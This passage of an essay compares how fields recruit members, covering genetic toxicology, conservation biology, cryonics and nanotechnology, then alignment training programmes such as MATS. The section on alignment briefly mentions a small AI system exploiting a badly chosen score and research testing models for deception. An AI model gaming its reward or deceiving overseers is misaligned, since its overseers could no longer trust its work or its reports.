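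Its leaders were friendlier to industry. Drug and chemical companies gave about $6,000 towards the second annual conference, and in 1974 members elected two company scientists to executive office. Hollaender thought companies would resist regulation less if they took part from the start. He later recalled that some academics complained, but Frickel found little sign of a long dispute in the archives.

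Within these limits, members were politically active. They formed committees to review suspected mutagens such as caffeine, mercury and the artificial sweetener cyclamate. A committee formed in 1972 had the task of extending the Delaney Clause, a law against cancer-causing food additives, to mutagens. In 1975 another committee, with seventeen members, argued in *Science* that it was crucial to identify mutagens before they could damage the population's genes. Some of the society's leaders testified before Congress. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the government require tests of new chemicals for effects including mutation, which created a market for the skills the society had been teaching.

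Members mixed activism with research, choosing which chemicals to study partly on moral grounds and wanting the results to change the law. But they kept activism out of the society's public position, which let companies, regulators and environmentalists all use its data without seeming to take sides.

Frickel thinks this neutrality was essential, and contrasts it with the Japanese society, whose representative reported in 1972 that left-wing parties were using the issue to attack the government. But the damage seems to have been limited. According to *The 10th anniversary of the publication of genes and environment*, a memoir by one of the Japanese society's early members, 147 people attended the society's first meeting that August.

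### From future generations to cancer

In 1973 Ames and his colleagues reported that "carcinogens are mutagens", meaning that chemicals that cause cancer tend to cause mutations too. The claim was somewhat too strong, but it let companies use a cheap bacterial test to look for cancer risks before paying for long animal experiments. Cancer worried the public and attracted research money. Genetic toxicologists gradually focused less on mutations in eggs and sperm, which parents can pass on, and more on mutations in the rest of the body.

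By the late 1970s, Crow had the register, better tests and routine testing of new chemicals that he had asked for. Monitoring of human populations, which would have shown whether the founders' main fear was justified, fell far short of what he wanted. Genetic toxicologists secured their place in science largely by helping with a different problem, somewhat as bioethicists secured theirs by answering officials' questions about consent.

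Former allies also came to opposite conclusions. In its introduction to a podcast on Ames, the Science History Institute says he went from being a hero of the environmental movement to calling concerns about chemicals overblown. Samuel Epstein, the society's first secretary, spent decades accusing the cancer research establishment of neglecting pollution. According to Frickel, neither had to give up his scientific credentials for his political views.

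The field has continued since Hollaender died in 1986. *The general Assembly of the International Association of Environmental Mutagenesis and Genomics Societies* reports that the association had 13 member societies and about 4,000 members in 2017. *The establishment, development and future of the Chinese environmental mutagen society* says the Chinese society grew out of a seminar that Hollaender asked for in 1981. The Indian society held its golden jubilee meeting in January 2025, and *Report of the 47th annual conference and the golden jubilee year meeting* mentions a methods workshop the day before, much like those of the 1970s.

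### Soulé's crisis discipline

Conservation biologists stated their values in the field's founding documents. The biologist Michael Soulé set them out in his *BioScience* essay *What Is Conservation Biology?* (Soulé, 1985). He called conservation biology a "crisis discipline", in which people must act before they know all the facts, and compared its relation to biology with that of surgery to physiology. For example, officials might ask a biologist whether a planned reserve is large enough for a rare cat when the only data are ten sightings and construction starts next month. If the biologist refuses to guess, the builders will decide without a biologist's advice.

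Soulé also listed the field's ethical premises: the diversity of organisms, ecological complexity and evolution are all good, and living diversity has value in itself, whether or not people can use it. He accepted that nobody could prove these premises by experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology* notes that many people have likened the field to medicine, which also rests on an ethical aim. The comparison is fair in that doctors don't have to prove that health is good before they treat anyone. The fields differ in that almost every patient wants to get well, while some people affected by conservation, such as sheep farmers, may not want more wolves.

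Soulé recruited some of the first members himself. In the Society for Conservation Biology's *The Soul(é) of Conservation*, a colleague recalls a phone call from Soulé, then a stranger to him, who had left a full-time post at the University of California to enter a Buddhist monastery. Soulé wanted to invite him to a meeting on conservation. When the colleague asked what that was, Soulé replied, "Well, whatever it is, you are doing it!"

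The society began in 1985 and its journal, *Conservation Biology*, in 1987. More than 200 people attended its first annual meeting, held in Montana in June 1987, and younger students and faculty were among those drawn to the society, according to a history of the field on the website Kottu. Universities started courses and graduate degrees in conservation biology. The *SCB Strategic Plan, 2006-2010* (2006) reports that the society had by then opened an office in Washington, launched a second journal, this one for people who manage land and wildlife, and become an international organisation. By 2010 its board included the director of the David H. Smith Conservation Fellowship, which supports recent doctoral graduates who work on practical conservation problems.

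The Society for Conservation Biology was much more willing to engage in politics than the Environmental Mutagen Society. Its newsletter *Clout of Africa* (2007) announced that the board would rebuild its policy committee with a representative from every membership section. Members also discussed whom the field was for. One commenter on the society's *Revision of SCB Code of Ethics (Statement of Values)* (2004) warned that unless the society sought out practitioners, most of its studies would be "only academic exercises".

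### The removal of an editor

Erica Fleishman took over as editor of *Conservation Biology* at the start of 2010. She had edited all 64 issues of the newsletter that the Society for Conservation Biology (2009) had published by then. In 2012 the society removed her in a dispute over whether authors should keep advocacy out of research papers.

Suppose a paper reports that owls raise fewer young near forest roads and concludes that the government should close the roads. That recommendation also depends on how much the roads are worth to the people who drive on them, which data on owls can't show. An editor has good reason to ask the authors to defend the recommendation or cut it. But Soulé founded the field on the idea that biologists should make recommendations, and authors who believe the roads should close may feel that leaving this out makes the paper less honest.

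Paul Beier, the society's president from 2011 to 2013, defended advocacy in an article for the Endangered Species Coalition. He wrote that large majorities of members had consistently supported it, and that conservation biologists do not gain credibility by publishing results and otherwise keeping quiet. A majority of members can decide what their society does, but their support is weak evidence that a logging company or a sceptical senator will believe its papers. Experiments on whether advocacy lowers trust in scientists are better evidence.

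The journal does not seem to have suffered lasting damage among scientists. The Society for Conservation Biology lists its CiteScore, a common measure of how often recent articles are cited, as 10.5, which is high for the subject. But many people who cite the journal probably share its premises, so the score is weak evidence of credibility with anyone else.

The episode is evidence against the society's openness, because future editors could learn from it that questioning authors' recommendations is risky. But Fleishman was arguing about what belongs in a research paper and did not deny that extinction is bad, so her removal shows less about how conservation biologists would treat someone who rejected their basic premises.

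### For nature's sake or for people's

A public argument between Soulé and Peter Kareiva dealt more directly with those premises. Kareiva, then chief scientist of The Nature Conservancy, a large charity that protects land, wanted conservationists to do more for people, work with companies, and stop treating untouched wilderness as the ideal. In 2012 he and Michelle Marvier answered Soulé's founding essay with one called "What Is Conservation Science?" Soulé objected that this approach would abandon species that nobody found useful. A mangrove swamp that shields a town from storms would do well under either approach, but a rare, useless snail has a much better chance if people think it matters in itself. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science* describes the two men on stage at a conference in Tacoma, before an audience of future ecologists who already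 knew that their field had to choose a direction.

To find out whether conservationists in general were so divided, Sandbrook, Fisher and colleagues (2019), in *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided*, analysed the views of 9,264 conservationists from 149 countries. Their online survey, launched in April 2017, asked people how far they agreed with statements about what to conserve, why and how. Respondents who finished could see their position plotted on a diagram of the debate alongside everyone else's. The researchers then looked for answers that tended to go together.

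Sandbrook and colleagues found three independent dimensions in conservationists' views. People-centred conservation gives local communities benefits and a say in decisions. Science-led ecocentrism relies on scientific evidence and protects nature for its own sake. Conservation through capitalism uses markets and companies. The dimensions are independent, so someone who scores high on the first is not especially likely to score low on the second. A ranger in Kenya can believe both that villagers should help run a reserve and that its elephants have value whether or not tourists pay to see them. They also found that respondents did not fall into distinct clusters, so the quarrel between Soulé and Kareiva misleadingly suggested that the movement was split into two camps.

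There were still substantial disagreements, including over whether officials should ever move people to create protected areas, and over the worth of species that humans have brought in from elsewhere. The Cambridge Conservation Initiative's *Conservationists share 'core aims' but clash over ways forward, study finds* gives figures for views on economics and business:

| Statement | Respondents who agreed |
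| --- | --- |
| Corporations can be a positive force for conservation | 84% |
| Economic rationales risk displacing other motives for protecting species | 73% |
| Conservation needs the support of corporations | 62% |
| Economic arguments for conservation are risky | 61% |
| Conservationists should work with capitalism | 52% |

The University of Leeds' *Conservationists share core aims, but major rifts remain* (2019) also reports that women and people from Africa and South America leaned towards people-centred conservation, while men and North Americans tended to favour science-led conservation. Sandbrook and colleagues thought an unrepresentative group had dominated the public debate, so the field's range of ideas may have been wider than what appeared in its leading journals. Surveys of alignment researchers' opinions raise the same possibility about their field.

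Respondents chose whether to take the survey, and the sample leaned towards Europe and North America despite efforts to reach people elsewhere. A more basic limitation is that all the respondents were conservationists. Conservationists almost have to agree that ecosystems are worth maintaining, and the survey could not count any ecologists who stayed out of the field because they disagreed.

*A global analysis of factors predicting conservationists' values* (Luque-Lora, 2022), whose author also co-wrote the 2019 study, cites evidence that a significant proportion of conservationists favour concern for the welfare and lives of individual animals. Soulé had wanted to keep conservation separate from animal welfare, partly because protecting a rare plant may require killing the goats that eat it. Some people have evidently stayed in the field while rejecting a distinction that its founder thought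 important.

### What each field asked of its recruits

The Environmental Mutagen Society asked only that members share its purpose of studying mutagens and have relevant knowledge, so a chemist at a drug company could join without saying anything about future generations. This made it easy to recruit people who did not share the founders' fears, but once these people and their funders were numerous, few people were left to insist on studying inherited damage. Conservation biologists kept their field's founding concern at the centre of their work, but this meant they had to argue openly about their values, and someone who thought extinction unimportant had little reason to join.

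In both fields, governments needed answers that people with different values could check, such as whether a chemical causes mutations or how many owls live in a forest. Beier credited the US Endangered Species Act, which requires recovery plans for threatened species, with helping make conservation scientists comfortable with advocacy. The act also gave officials a reason to hire them. Both fields succeeded, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a moral purpose ruins a field when governments do not need such answers from it.

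Frickel and Gross's proposition about high-status insiders fits genetic toxicology better than any earlier case. The founders had secure jobs, so activism carried little risk for them. The proposition fits Soulé less well. He had studied under the well-known biologist Paul Ehrlich, but by 1985 he was an adjunct professor who had to explain who he was on the phone.

Resources mattered to genetic toxicology because government laboratories already paid most of the society's leaders, and cuts to basic research funding made those leaders readier to change direction. A movement may therefore gain recruits when an older field runs short of money, a possibility the theory does not emphasise. There is also good evidence that recruitment sites mattered, since the workshops and Oak Ridge fellowships brought in people from other disciplines. Frickel found that the founders knew each other mainly through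 genetics and federal institutions, and less as teachers and students.

The evidence on framing is weaker than it looks. Frickel shows in detail how genetic toxicology's founders adapted their message. They told local citizens about families with genetic diseases, and told cancer researchers that studying mutations could help explain tumours. But his evidence that these arguments persuaded people is mostly that the field grew. Frickel also published the general theory with Gross the year after this book, so we would expect his own case to fit it. Conservation biology is a more independent test, and it fits the theory less well. Soulé's premises were likely to put off people who did not already share them, yet the field grew.

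## Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology: movements kept outside science

Genetic toxicologists and conservation biologists had journals, courses and students within a few years of founding their societies. The advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology attracted far more publicity, but decades later hardly any university trained or employed people to work on either. Cryonics is preserving people at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is the engineer Eric Drexler's plan for machines that build objects by placing molecules with atomic precision. Scientists in the nearest disciplines rejected both, and Muehlhauser suspects that the advocates were partly responsible.

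### Frozen bodies and amateur societies

In 1949 the English biologist Christopher Polge showed that sperm could survive freezing and thawing. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, argued in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964) that whole people might survive it too. Song and Dever write in *Brain Freeze* that he thought freezing might become standard care for the dying within five years.

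Cryonics relies on cold to slow chemical decay. By Song and Dever's rule of thumb, a century in liquid nitrogen does about as much damage as thirteen minutes at body temperature. Most cells in a kidney survive freezing and thawing, but the ice that forms during cooling crushes the connections between them, and the organ fails. Cryonicists now replace the blood with antifreeze chemicals, which can harden like glass without forming crystals. Even so, nobody has taken a complex animal through the full procedure and revived it.

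Ettinger's readers set up small societies, and in 1967 the Cryonics Society of California froze its first person, a psychology professor named James Bedford. These groups relied on relatives to keep paying for refrigeration, and most relatives stopped after a year or two. *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (Shoffstall, 2016) describes how the New York society collapsed in 1974 and how nine thawed and decomposed bodies were found in the Californian society's crypt five years later. Alcor, founded in 1972, avoided depending on relatives by taking the whole payment in advance, often through life insurance.

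Alcor also came closest to creating a training route. Mike Darwin, a dialysis technician who at age 12 had entered a science fair with a project on freezing, became Alcor's president in 1983. He and Jerry Leaf, who had surgical experience, wrote checklists and case reports and tested their methods on animals. When they began the procedure on cats immediately after death, the brains looked perfect, but a 30-minute delay caused extensive damage to the synapses, the connections between nerve cells. They were building a kind of "cryonics school" when Leaf died of a heart attack in 1991, and Darwin could not keep it going alone. By contrast, the phage course had passed from Delbrück to Adams within three years, because it already had dozens of former students to draw on.

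### A book about assemblers

Drexler proposed his machines in a scientific journal in 1981, but his book *Engines of Creation* (1986) made them famous. It described "assemblers", devices that would position reactive molecules so that they joined in exactly the right place. Assemblers would be able to build almost anything, including more assemblers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) recalls that Drexler foresaw manufacturing without pollution, near-immortality, and colonies in space. He also warned that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines posed "basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

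Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for such technologies. He received a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology from MIT in 1991 and turned his thesis into a technical book, *Nanosystems*, but few students could follow the same path. Private donors largely sustained the work, as they did with cryonics.

Drexler's popular book did recruit one eminent scientist, Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996. Smalley said that reading the book in 1991 had got him started in nanotechnology, but he later became Drexler's best-known opponent.

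### How scientists draw a boundary

Philosophers have long tried to say what separates science from everything else. The sociologist Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked how scientists persuade other people that a rival isn't doing science. He called this boundary work. Scientists pick out certain characteristics of science and use them to draw a social boundary that excludes the rival. They are likely to do this when they want to expand into another profession's territory, keep authority and resources from competitors, or avoid blame for what others do with their work.

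Scientists emphasize different characteristics of science depending on the rival. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed useful facts when he contrasted science with religion, but pure theory when he contrasted it with engineering.

Gieryn's example of exclusion is phrenology, the attempt to read character from bumps on the skull. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists objected that phrenologists had religious ambitions, appealed to popular opinion and made claims too vague to test. One critic's measurements contradicted the claim that the cerebellum, a part of the brain, was larger in men. George Combe, the leading local phrenologist, replied that his science was "estimative", not exact. Combe failed to get a university chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenology section. Psychologists later adopted some phrenological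 ideas without accepting phrenologists into their field. The anatomists were protecting their own authority, but they were also right that skull bumps don't reveal character, so evidence of boundary work doesn't show that the excluded people had a good case.

### The cryobiologists' rule

Cryobiologists study living things at low temperatures, and cryonicists hoped they would be allies. *Cold War* (Darwin, 1991) is a history of the conflict that developed between the two groups, and Darwin admits to writing it as one of the "generals". Some cryobiologists were friendly at first. In 1968 Arthur Rowe, later a stern critic, advised the New York cryonics society by telephone while it was freezing its first patient. Others accepted research money from supporters of cryonics. But by about 1970, colleagues in the Society for Cryobiology had pressed every cryobiologist on the cryonics societies'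 scientific advisory board to resign.

In June 1981 Darwin attended the Society's annual meeting, where a session chairman unexpectedly invited him to show slides of the procedure to about fifteen people. A sympathetic cryobiologist later told him that the officers were horrified at the thought of a reporter in the room. That September the Society's president, Harold Meryman, wrote in a draft policy that selling the procedure "borders more on fraud than either faith or science". After cryonicists threatened to sue over the word "fraud", the board settled on "an act of faith, not science". *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010), a collection on a personal blog, includes the drafts and the final text.

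Members approved the statement by 93 to 7 percent in 1982, and new bylaws by 92 to 8 percent. Only 46 percent of about 395 members voted, but the margins make it hard to blame the rule on a few hostile officers. The rule was still in the Society for Cryobiology's amended *Bylaws* (1995), where section 2.04 allowed the governors, by a two-thirds vote, to keep out or expel anyone who engaged in or promoted "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation".

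The Society could reasonably decline to endorse a procedure that nobody had shown to work, but its rejection of two research abstracts in 1985 is harder to defend. Cryonicists had presented work on cooling dogs and replacing their blood, which did not involve freezing the dead. According to Darwin, the Society's president and treasurer defended the work and asked the researchers to leave out their affiliation and funding, which they agreed to do. The board voted ten to none, with one abstention, not to publish, on the grounds that publication would be "detrimental to the Society". The following year Peter Mazur, a director, wrote to the Society's lawyer that associating with "body-freezers" would harm cryobiologists' careers and might drive members away. This is boundary work as Gieryn describes it, because the board was judging the researchers rather than their research.

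The Society removed the rule in December 2017. In a new statement the next year, it described preserving the dead as "an act of speculation or hope, not science".

### Smalley, Drexler and the federal money

Chemists had more to lose from Drexler than cryobiologists had from Ettinger, because the American government was about to spend heavily on nanotechnology. The Clinton administration announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and federal agencies spent about $464 million on it in 2001. Most of the money went to new materials, electronics and instruments at the scale of billionths of a metre. Smalley had campaigned for the programme and feared that talk of runaway assemblers would turn the public against it.

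In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Richard Smalley argued that molecular assemblers could not work. He said that to control a reaction, a machine would have to hold every nearby atom, but its fingers would be too fat to all fit, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed their exchange that December.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Assemblers would position whole molecules, whose atoms would stay attached to their neighbours, as they do in enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells. Smalley then pointed out that the enzymes we know of need water, and nothing working in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler said he meant a dry factory with tiny conveyors and computers, where positioning alone would make each reaction reliable. Smalley answered that pushing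 two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that worked this way was probably "very, very short". He finished by accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children", after reading essays by pupils worried about self-copying robots.

Drexler was right that Smalley had begun by attacking something Drexler never proposed. But Smalley later asked which reactions would work. Answering that required experiments, and Drexler had mainly calculations. The Foresight Institute's *Smalley/Drexler debate MNT in C&E News cover story* presented the exchange as a failure to defend national policy.

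It came too late to decide that policy, since the initiative was already in its third year of spending. Two days after the magazine's publication date, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion over four years. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, argued that politicians thought they were paying for Drexler's vision, while industry had much more modest aims. If so, Drexler helped raise money that went almost entirely to other people. The law also ordered a study of whether manufacturing by molecular self-assembly was feasible. A National Research Council committee reported in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what Drexler's kind of system would achieve, and recommended experiments.

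### Bad manners or weak claims?

Muehlhauser proposes that both movements provoked their own exclusion. Their advocates courted the public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of established scientists, who resented the attention the advocates received and shut them out. Muehlhauser is very uncertain about this, and says that doubts about whether the ideas could work may fully explain the exclusion.

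The order of events only partly supports the first explanation. Drexler published in a scientific journal five years before his popular book, but he didn't publish his full technical case until six years after the book. Ettinger did go to the public first, but Rowe was still giving friendly advice four years later. Darwin claims that cryonicists' criticism of cryobiologists stayed mild until the mid-1970s. If he is right, the insults were more a result of the exclusion than a cause.

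By 1970, amateurs had started freezing people. Several cryobiologists told cryonicists that they would not object to them if they stopped doing this and funded basic research. The cryobiologists therefore seem to have objected mainly to the selling of an unproven procedure, which is a more serious complaint than seeking publicity.

Weak technical claims explain the slow growth of cryonics better than exclusion does. Even if the Society had welcomed every cryonicist in 1982, they would still have had no revived mammal to show a university or a government funder. But weak claims don't account for the dog abstracts, or for Meryman's 1978 letter, which called the goal of freezing humans "deeply disturbing". Some opponents didn't want cryonics to work. The two explanations may also reinforce each other, because exclusion discourages the people best able to improve the technique. Darwin reports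 that in 1981 a supervisor threatened to fire a leading organ researcher over his links to cryonics.

Later work on brain preservation suggests that a test outside scientists could check might have helped. In 2010 the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth proposed judging a preservation method by whether every synapse looks intact under an electron microscope, and he helped set up a prize for the first team to meet that standard. Aurelia Song, a recent graduate, won it by fixing brains with chemicals before adding antifreeze, and published the method in 2015 with the cryobiologist Greg Fahy. Neuroscientists could check the pictures without believing that anyone could be revived, much as toxicologists could use the Ames test without fearing for future generations. The pictures don't show that revival is possible, and many cryonicists rejected the method because nobody knows how to undo the chemical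 fixing.

### What the failures say about the theory

Both cases fit Frickel and Gross's propositions, mostly because the movements lacked the conditions those propositions link to success. Neither movement began with discontented insiders of high status, and the insider Drexler did inspire rejected his central claim. Cryonicists also lacked money. In 1974 they turned down a cryobiologist's proposal to test their methods because they couldn't afford it, and Ettinger later thought that larger research grants would have won cryobiologists' support or at least their silence. The 1982 rule also threatened their access to the meetings where they were most likely to find trained recruits. Drexler framed nanotechnology as a source of both abundance and catastrophe, which appealed to politicians but alarmed the chemists he needed.

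Weak claims would also produce this pattern. If cryonicists had revived a preserved dog, or nanotechnologists had built a working assembler, their movement would have attracted insiders, money and students however its members behaved. Frickel and Gross leave the truth of a movement's ideas out of their theory, so these failures can't show how much the missing allies mattered.

### What became of them, and the link to AI

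Cryonics is still small in 2026. Alcor counted 1,397 members and 189 preserved patients at the end of 2021, and has since passed 1,500 members. Fortune (2024) reported that Tomorrow Biostasis, a Berlin company, had about 700 paying members, typically healthy people in their thirties who worked in technology. The company had preserved four people by the end of 2023. Song, who cancelled an Alcor membership, now thinks good preservation requires a team to start within 12 minutes of a planned death, which rules out most people.

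In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, and most of what people call nanotechnology is chemistry and materials science. Parts of Drexler's programme have succeeded under other names, as some phrenological ideas did. Drexler's 1981 paper proposed designing new proteins as a first step toward molecular assembly, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing such proteins, though for purposes such as medicine.

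The first people to worry about advanced AI overlapped with both movements. Drexler wrote about the dangers of thinking machines in 1986, while affiliated with MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and later worked at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Yudkowsky urged his readers to sign up for cryonics, and LessWrong has practical advice on the paperwork in *RE Alcor Lifetime Membership. Is it worth it?* Early alignment researchers also worked mostly outside universities and relied on private donors, and academics were suspicious of them.

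But machine-learning researchers later took up alignment questions themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had several authors at Google, and safety papers are now common at the field's main conferences. Cryobiologists never took up revival as a research problem, and few chemists took up molecular assemblers. One reason for the difference is that a machine-learning researcher who doubted every forecast about superhuman AI could still train a small system, watch it exploit a badly chosen score, and publish the result.

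## How alignment finds, trains and employs people

Early alignment researchers could not take a degree in the subject, and hardly anyone advertised jobs in it. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do a lot of good, estimates that a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand did in 2025. It attributes some of the growth to public interest in AI, but much of it to deliberate recruiting and training, which 80,000 Hours also does.

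### From a web forum to a career ladder

The first employers were small institutes. MIRI dates from 2000 and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford from 2005. People mostly found them by reading. Asya Bergal, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving, collected several career histories in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, including Ryan Kidd's. Kidd read LessWrong and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction at school, but only began to expect human-level AI soon around 2020, when he met the idea again through effective altruism. He helped run an effective altruism group during his physics doctorate in Queensland and took an introductory course on AI safety. After two institutes turned him down, he joined the pilot of a new fellowship, MATS, and sent an organiser a document on how to improve it. He has helped lead MATS since late 2022.

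Adam, another of Bergal's subjects, started in a student AI safety reading group at Harvard, where he made most of his close friends. At one of the group's retreats, he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. He applied to MATS, worked with Redwood as a fellow, and took time off his degree to stay. Bergal chose people she thought were doing valuable work, so her examples are all cases where recruitment succeeded.

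By 2026 there was a recognised route into alignment research. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* lists the usual steps: an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, a technical bootcamp called ARENA, a remote research project with a mentor through a programme called SPAR, then MATS, then a junior research job. BlueDot has only seven staff, but according to 80,000 Hours it has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours reasons that BlueDot would deserve credit for almost 100 of those careers if its course made each person 10 percent more likely to join the field, but the 10 percent is an assumption that nobody has tested.

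Roman, who described the whole route into alignment work for the Effective Altruism Forum, also identified where people drop out. Student groups collapse when nobody will take over as leader. Beginners apply to MATS first, are rejected and get discouraged. Some people who get a fellowship go from one to the next without ever taking a job.

### Getting into MATS

MATS began as a part-time project by Stanford students. Its name first stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors from AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. For summer 2026, MATS offered twelve weeks in Berkeley, in London or online, with a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, and a research manager for each fellow. It then added a ten-week autumn cohort, for a total of three cohorts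 a year. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months.

MATS also chooses the mentors. It accepted every mentor applicant in summer 2022, but only 27 percent for winter 2026. *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), a MATS job advertisement, says the person hired will propose how to divide fellows among mentors and research agendas, and compares the work to grantmaking. The comparison is fair, since an agenda that gets six fellows will probably produce more papers than one that gets none.

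The number of completed applications rose from 878 three cohorts earlier to 2,210 for summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* After removing duplicates, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures:

| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
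| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview, or otherwise considered by a mentor | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model rejected applicants who clearly fell short, and then graded the rest. For experimental research, which attracted the most applicants, the grade was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

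MATS multiplied an applicant's research score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it was adjacent, and 0.60 if it was distant. A physicist who scored 8 out of 10 for research and 6 for everything else would get a grade of 7.0 if her experience counted as directly relevant, but 5.4 if it counted as distant. A rule like this would have counted against Delbrück when he moved from physics to biology.

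The grade agreed only moderately with what mentors wanted. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compared experimental applicants whom a mentor had ranked with those who reached the mentors but were not ranked. The ranked applicant had the higher grade in about 68 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50 percent. Among 87 applicants who took the same work test, the grade was almost unrelated to performance, though they had all passed the same filter, which makes any relationship harder to see. Personal contact seems to have counted for more. Of the 14 applicants who had failed the second stage but were trainees of the mentor Neel Nanda, 57 percent were ranked, mostly through a separate process that he ran.

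Applications were not much better at predicting how fellows would do once they arrived. In three earlier cohorts, application information accounted for 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* MATS concludes that ranking the best applicants against each other is "largely guesswork". So many of the people it rejects must be about as good as many it accepts.

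MATS also asks applicants to put the risks from AI in order, and scores how closely their order matches its own reference list. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1 percent of applicants in the top fifth on this score and 3.8 percent of those in the bottom fifth. This may be partly because people who know the field's arguments do better research. But the score can't distinguish someone who has never heard the usual arguments from someone who has studied them and disagrees.

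Applying takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on one unsuccessful application to MATS, including 13 on the parts for individual mentors. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 percent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before.

### What difference MATS makes

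MATS reports that 446 people had completed the programme before summer 2026. It also reports that about 80 percent of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and about 10 percent have co-founded an organisation in the field. If the 80 percent figure held for all 446, about 357 of them would be working in AI safety or security. As with the phage course, many of them might have entered the field anyway, but MATS is much better placed to find out how many than the organisers of the phage course were.

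In summer 2026, MATS mentors considered 189 applicants good enough to rank. Of these, 126 got offers and 63 were put on a waiting list. MATS could ask both groups in two years where they work. If 80 percent of the fellows and 60 percent of those who never got a place were working in AI safety, the programme's effect would be closer to 20 percentage points than to 80. Even 20 points would probably be too high, because mentors put their favourites at the top of their rankings.

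When MATS surveyed its alumni in late 2025, 32 of the 123 who replied credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections, and 21 with a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that successful alumni are more likely to answer. The kind of help matters because better skills make the field more capable, while a stronger CV may only help a fellow get a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have had.

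New organisations are better evidence of a real effect because they create jobs. Marius Hobbhahn paused a doctorate in machine learning, joined MATS in early 2023, and then started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He says Apollo would almost certainly not exist without MATS.

### The funder's surveys

Coefficient Giving has twice asked people in and around the field what led them there. Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran the first survey in 2020, and Rose presents the results in *Introduction & Takeaways*. Rose describes the respondents as a subset of people doing, or interested in, work on the long-term future, and guesses that the survey took the typical respondent about three hours. Leaders of some of the organisations it asked about, including 80,000 Hours and MIRI, advised on the design.

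The second survey, in 2023, had 329 respondents. They included employees of AI companies, staff at policy and research organisations, and promising people early in their careers. One question asked them to name the four most important influences on their career, without giving them a list to choose from. Bergal reports the answers:

| Influence | Respondents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
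| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. She takes this as evidence that cheap, simple projects can reliably change careers.

The result depends heavily on whom the funder asked. Coefficient Giving looked for people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, what it considered valuable work on global catastrophic risks. It has spent years supporting student groups, so it will know many people who came through them. It is less likely to know a machine-learning professor who began studying reward hacking after reading a conference paper. The survey also doesn't include anyone whom a student group put off. The survey is therefore good evidence about how people entered the community around Coefficient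 Giving, but weak evidence about alignment researchers in general.

The answers are also three years old, and MATS was much smaller when people gave them. More recent surveys have mostly covered what employers want. For example, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports the hiring needs of leaders of AI safety organisations.

### Counting the field

According to the most detailed count of the field, from September 2025, the equivalent of about 600 full-time people work in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. An earlier count put the figures at 300 technical and 100 non-technical in 2022. That is an increase from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or about 40 percent a year.

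That is probably too fast, because the later count included organisations that the earlier one had missed. Trends fitted to the newer data show technical staff growing by 21 percent a year and non-technical staff by about 30 percent. Projected back to 2022, these trends give about 340 technical and 230 non-technical people, and overall growth of about 25 percent a year. That growth rate is probably too low, because the newer method assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started. The true rate may well be between 25 and 40 percent.

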